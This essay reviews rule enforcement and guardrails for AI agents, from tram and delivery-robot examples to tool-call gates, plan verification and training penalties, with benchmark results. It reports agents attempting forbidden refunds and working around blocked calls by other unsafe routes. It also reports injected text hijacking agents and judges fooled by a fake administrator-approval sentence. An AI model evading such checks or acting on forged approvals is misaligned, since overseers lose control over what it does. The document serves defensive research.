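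The perfect score for Lex-O is encouraging but limited evidence. Alcaraz built the six problems from the same factors as the definition, so they mainly test whether the method implements that definition. The comparison with the reward-only agent is also too easy, because in three of its five failures that agent broke the norm without triggering an exception. An agent that first avoided violations and then maximised reward would have better tested how common norm avoidance is.

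Norm avoidance is also hard to detect from the outside. A tram that waited for more passengers leaves the same record of departures and speeds as one whose doors jammed. The difference is whether the tram could have left on time, and a monitor that observes only what happened cannot always determine that. For the same reason, Schneider's monitors could not enforce secrecy exactly. A check for norm avoidance needs a model of the agent's alternatives, which makes it much more demanding than testing whether a robot is in a room.

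### Where the ethical decisions are made

The objection from deontic logic succeeds against a single check that joins all of an agent's norms with "and", but not against a separate check for each norm combined with a ranking or a set of penalties. With separate checks, an agent can break one rule when it has to and then carry out the duty that follows from breaking it, which critics thought a boolean formula could not express.

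But people then make most of the ethical judgements outside the individual checks, when they decide what counts as eating a ghost, which exception comes last, how many late arrivals are as bad as a collision, and who is responsible for a closed door. These decisions can be wrong even when every check works correctly. They are at least written down, so a resident who objects to the delivery robot's behaviour can find the relevant rule and ask someone to change it. That would be much harder if the robot had learned its norms from examples.

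Written decisions may still miss cases. The designer who allowed the robot into the room when the corridor was blocked was probably thinking of a fallen shelf or a locked door. Adding "unless the robot blocked it" fixes one loophole, but the robot might also wait until the hour when a caretaker always closes the door. Before a program can test for norm avoidance, someone has to decide, based on the rule's purpose, whether such waiting counts.

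## What checks have achieved in language-model agents

The rules for a language-model agent that handles an airline's bookings are much easier to test than a rule about waiting for a caretaker. For example, only the person who made a booking may cancel it, and the airline's database already records who made it.

Such an agent acts through tool calls. The model writes the name of a function and its arguments, such as "cancel booking 17", and ordinary software runs the function. A check can act between these two steps, testing the proposed call against the database and the log of earlier calls. Depending on the result, the software runs the call, refuses it and returns the reason to the model, or refers the decision to a person. If a language model steered the delivery robot, "go to room 12" would be a tool call, and the check would look up room 12 on the map before the robot moved.

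### One rule, call by call

Suppose the agent must confirm a customer's identity before cancelling a booking. A monitor could store a single bit, "identity confirmed", and refuse every cancellation until it changes. But a customer could then confirm her own identity and cancel a stranger's booking. A better check compares the customer with the booking:

cancel(r) passes if an earlier call identified a customer u, and the database lists u as the owner of r

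| Proposed call | What the log and database show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel booking 17 | No customer identified yet | Refused, with a message to confirm identity first |
| Look up the customer by email | The rule does not restrict lookups | Runs and returns "Ana" |
| Cancel booking 23 | Booking 23 belongs to Ben | Refused |
| Cancel booking 17 | Booking 17 belongs to Ana | Runs |

A developer could write the simpler version in AgentSpec, an enforcement system by Wang, Poskitt and Sun. Each AgentSpec rule has a trigger (the agent is about to cancel a booking), predicates (no earlier call has identified the customer) and an enforcement action (refuse the call). Kamath, Zhang and colleagues object in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) that such rules can't refer to the data that tools store, such as who owns a booking. Rules in their own system, Agent-C, can.

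### Checking a call as the model writes it

Agent-C translates the rules and the log into logical formulas. When the model proposes a call, a solver adds it to the log and checks whether any continuation could still satisfy every rule. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C records an error message for the model to take into account.

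Language models write in small pieces of text called tokens. If the developer runs the model directly, Agent-C can delete the rejected call's tokens and resume from that point. Commercial models don't give outsiders enough access for this, so Agent-C has to prompt them again. With one small open model, deleting and rewriting used 40–54% fewer output tokens than prompting again.

Kamath and colleagues prove that after every call Agent-C allows, the rules can still be satisfied. This is weaker than a shield's guarantee, which holds for every outcome in the shield's model, because Agent-C's solver only checks that some possible sequence of later calls and results would satisfy the rules. The difference doesn't matter for the cancellation rule, since the agent can always refrain from cancelling. But under the rule "after opening a file, close it", Agent-C lets the agent open the file and can't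 make it close the file later. If the file is still open when the run ends, the run finishes in an error state, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The researchers tested Agent-C on 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline, with another language model playing the customer:

| Model and setting | Guardrail | Runs that kept every rule | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
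| Qwen3-32B, shop | None | 38% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | AgentSpec | 84% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | Agent-C | 100% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | None | 35% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | AgentSpec | 79% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | Agent-C | 100% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | None | 93% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | Agent-C | 100% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | None | 70% | 42% |
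| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | Agent-C | 100% | 44% |

In a further 17 shop tests, the customer tried to get something the rules forbade. Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in five tests without a guardrail and in none with Agent-C. In one case, it tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account instead of the original credit card, although its instructions prohibited this.

### When a gate raises the success rate

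Agent-C increased the number of tasks agents completed, even though it only refuses calls. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) explain why in *Reason Less, Verify More*. In their airline tests, the cancellation tool accepts any valid booking number, even when the airline's policy forbids the cancellation. The tool reports no error, so the agent tells the customer that the cancellation succeeded, and the database is now wrong. Silent failures like this made up 78% of the failures they observed with GPT-4o mini, a small model. Refusing the call gives the agent a chance to do the task properly.

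The gates are short programs that read the tool's name, the arguments and the database, and return "allow" or "reject". Four gates raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on 50 tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks on which all five attempts succeeded rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected a tool call.

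The gates differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each refused call with the benchmark's own solution to the task:

| Gate | Calls refused | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Is this booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 161 |
| Has the agent read the record before changing it? | 90 | 70 |
| Does the baggage change follow the allowance? | 42 | 2 |
| Does the change leave the number of passengers alone? | 9 | 9 |

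The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage gate was just as deterministic and nearly always wrong.

Gates also failed when the agent couldn't recover from a refusal. In one task, the gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts. In a shop whose tools already rejected forbidden calls, gates added nothing, and a bug in one gate blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, still attempted forbidden calls in 43 of 250 runs. Its success rate rose from 61% to 72% with the gates, but this result is less certain because the researchers did not repeat it.

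Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates for the same tasks they tested them on, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks. Each refusal also came with an explanation, and they did not measure how much of the gain came from the explanation alone.

### Telling the model or stopping it

A cheaper alternative is to put the rule in the model's instructions. Zhang and colleagues, whose study of task state compares gates with written reminders, gave a large open model projects of 15 steps. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned finished ones again, and the agent had to perform each permitted step exactly once:

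| What the agent received | Projects completed without a mistake |
|---|---|
| The instructions and the conversation | 38% |
| The same, plus an accurate checklist at every turn | 55% |
| An instruction at every turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same instruction, plus a gate that refused wrong steps | 98% |

In one example, the agent repeated a step that the checklist had marked as done. When the model reasoned before each turn, the difference between the last two rows was no longer significant, so a capable model may need the gate less.

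The gate was harmful when it relied on a poor guess. In another benchmark, the agent had to recognise from ordinary conversation when a task was due. Enforcing the software's guess made a smaller model do worse than it did with no help.

*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared giving an agent rules as text in its prompt with enforcing the same rules through guards that block actions. In a simulated science laboratory, an agent can end the experiment immediately by selecting the object under test before the thermometer. There, 70% of runs contained a violation without added rules, 70% with the rules in the prompt, and 0% with guards. On a simulated shopping site, the figures were 40%, 39% and 1%.

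Guards and explanations worked best together. In the laboratory, with a different model, an explanation after each mistake raised the average score by 5.7 points, and adding a guard raised the gain to 8.6. However, as in most of the game experiments, these rules helped the agent do its own task.

### Verifying a plan before the first call

A gate that checks one call at a time may block a step when it is too late to complete the task another way. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the model first writes a plan as a small program with branches, and the plan is verified before any tool runs.

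Suppose the airline allows a cancellation only if the customer booked within the past 24 hours and has not yet flown. The model's plan looks up the booking, calculates its age, and cancels it if the age is 24 hours or less. The verifier rejects this plan because one path reaches the cancellation without checking whether the customer has flown, and it sends the model a description of the fault. It also tests whether each call meets the tool's requirements and whether the plan could get stuck. A plan with branches for "under 24 hours" and "over 24 hours" would get stuck at exactly 24 hours because neither branch covers that case.

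Soteria can also handle some duties that a gate cannot enforce. For example, one rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. The verifier can require every successful path through the plan to include that step.

The agent may still depart from its plan, and some plans fail verification after eight repair attempts. Soteria therefore also has a monitor that checks every call. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look through the remaining steps of the plan for another way to proceed.

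He and colleagues ran 207 tasks with four models. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest:

| Tasks | Guardrail | Runs that kept every rule | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | None | 82% | 52% |
| Airline | AgentSpec | 86% | 56% |
| Airline | Soteria | 100% | 88% |
| Shop | None | 88% | 47% |
| Shop | AgentSpec | 89% | 38% |
| Shop | Soteria | 100% | 90% |
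| Files and documents | None | 56% | 12% |
| Files and documents | AgentSpec | 47% | 9% |
| Files and documents | Soteria | 100% | 19% |

The unguarded agent finished 30% of the file tasks, including those where it committed violations. Soteria finished fewer tasks overall but more without violations. It also cost more on the airline tasks, at about 80 cents per task instead of 32.

Verification itself seems to have contributed little to these gains. With GPT-5.4 mini on the airline tasks, the success rate was 44% with an unverified plan and 46% with a verified one. A library of ready-made sub-plans raised it to 50%, and the monitor raised it to 60%. With the sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

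The perfect compliance was measured against the written rules. People spent a few hours on each set of rules. While auditing the results, He and colleagues corrected wrong rules and added missing ones. An airline would have to find such mistakes while serving real customers.

### What a gate can guarantee

Ray proves that the guarantee depends on where the facts come from. If the gate receives true facts, it can enforce exactly the safety properties whose violations it can detect with its memory, without interfering with an agent that complies. Examples include verifying identity before granting access, capping daily payments and sending nothing after the user withdraws permission.

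The language used to write the rules needs limits. If rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can determine, for every set of rules, whether that set forbids anything. A developer could install rules that never take effect and have no general way to find out. Ray identifies a smaller language, with counters that only go up, for which a program can always determine this.

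Other rules require judgement. Enforcing "Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient" requires a judge to decide whether a message contains personal data. The judge is usually another language model that gives the message a score. A stricter threshold on that score lets fewer violations through but blocks more harmless messages. Extra software that uses only the same information cannot improve on the best trade-off between these errors that a given judge allows.

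A designer can set the judge's threshold from examples of known violations, with a statistical guarantee that holds if future violations resemble those examples. Suppose an agent may attempt ten violations in a task, and the chance that any gets through must not exceed 5%. Dividing that limit equally allows a 0.5% chance for each attempt. The method can't guarantee a rate below 1/(n + 1) from n examples, so the designer needs at least 199 known violations, even if the judge catches all of them.

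Ray's own test had only 35 violations. With half of them available for setting the threshold, all 23 judges had to block everything to meet a 5% limit on missed violations. At a 10% limit, one judge missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

Blocking also changes what an agent does next, so testing a gate on recordings of an ungated agent can give misleading results. Ray reran 389 tasks containing hidden text meant to hijack the agent. One gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with the gate in place. A second gate stopped 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only with it in place, so it was little better than no gate.

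### Where the rules come from

Somebody has to write the rules, and experts make mistakes in both directions. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, tested expert-written AgentSpec rules on recordings of agents that people had labelled safe or unsafe. Their program, AutoSpec, then revised the rules:

| Setting | Rules | False alarms | Unsafe runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | Experts' | 31 | 1 |
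| Running code | AutoSpec's | 2 | 0 |
| Household robot | Experts' | 0 | 35 |
| Household robot | AutoSpec's | 4 | 3 |

AutoSpec collects the runs that the current rules get wrong, finds which predicates separate the false alarms from the missed dangers, and tries small edits to the rules. In one example, it starts with the rule "block any program that contacts the network". This rule blocked nine harmless programs that were only installing software, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. The rule also missed a program that stole passwords, so AutoSpec adds "or reads credentials and contacts an outside server". A person can read the edited rule and object to it.

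AutoSpec can combine only the predicates that programmers have supplied, between 16 and 24 in each setting. If none of them detects a sleeping resident, AutoSpec cannot produce a rule about sleeping residents, however many complaints it receives. The household result may also be too favourable. Its figures account for all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset, which suggests that the test included runs AutoSpec had learned from.

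MetaAct learns rules from an agent's failures. A language model chooses one of six rule templates, such as "do A once before B", and fills in the details. The software then replays old runs and rejects a rule if it would have blocked too many useful actions. In an early test that gave the model only failed runs, the proposed rule blocked 61% of successful runs. On a shopping site, an agent using AgentSpec with rules written by a language model completed no purchases correctly, while a simple agent without rules completed 18% correctly.

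Models may also translate written policies into formal rules. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, that only 25–34% of such translations on one benchmark had the right meaning. Kamath and colleagues got better results when Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the shop's policy for Agent-C. A small agent performed exactly as well with those rules as with handwritten ones. This was a single short policy with clear terms, so the result doesn't show that a model could translate a vaguer instruction such as "respect the residents' privacy".

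### Safe calls and unsafe tasks

Tool calls that are harmless separately can be harmful together. An agent's job may include reading a password file and contacting an outside server, but doing one after the other may be theft. A check that records earlier calls can block this sequence if someone has anticipated it. The predictive guardrails tested on shopping carts offer another way to catch such sequences when a program can estimate the eventual harm.

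When a check blocks an unsafe call, the agent sometimes works around the restriction instead of stopping, and may make another unsafe call. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which guardrails blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

This result seems to contradict the gains from Agent-C, Soteria and the airline gates. Coverage may explain the difference, since those systems refused every violation of the rules they enforced, while a guardrail that stops 94% still leaves some possible. It also comes from a single study. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main findings, including related ones that rest on one or two studies in narrow settings.

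### Correct checks with false inputs

The cancellation gate worked well partly because it took its facts from the database and ignored what customers said. In one test, the customer gave a false account of a booking to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gate handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without it did so in at most one.

Other facts are harder to protect. In Agent-C's shop, looking up a customer by email counts as confirming identity, so anyone who knows a customer's email address can pass as that customer. Some rules require the customer's approval, which the agent records by calling a tool named "action confirmed". A model that called this tool without asking the customer would still satisfy the check.

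A judge that reads text is even easier to deceive. When Ray added a short sentence claiming that an administrator had already approved the request, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. If the delivery robot may enter the private room when the resident calls, it matters a great deal whether "the resident has called" comes from a button beside the bed or from a message anyone could have written.

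### Penalties in training

Penalties can also shape a language model's behaviour during training. One widely used training method has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If the delivery robot makes 16 attempts and takes the long route in only one, any penalty above 1.71 gives that attempt an advantage of 3.87 and each of the others −0.26. A penalty of 2 therefore has the same effect as one of 2,000. But if all 16 attempts go through the private room, every score equals the average, so the penalty has no effect.

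*SafeDojo* (2026) uses this method to train robots controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. To avoid choosing a fixed penalty by hand, its authors calculate separate advantages for reward and safety cost and combine them:

combined advantage = reward advantage − η × cost advantage

Training adjusts the multiplier η automatically, as it did λ. In the delivery example, the long route has the higher combined advantage once η is above 1. This threshold, unlike the one for an ordinary penalty, is the same whether the parcel is worth 10 or 100, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward.

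The robots practise inside a program that predicts what their cameras would show, so they break nothing while learning from their mistakes. The program and the component that estimates collisions still needed recordings of 750 collisions, all from a simulator. On the obstacle arrangements used for training, the method completed tasks without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than the best of six alternatives, one of which was a filter that corrects actions at run time. With obstacles in new places, it did only about as well as the best method that trains without such a program.
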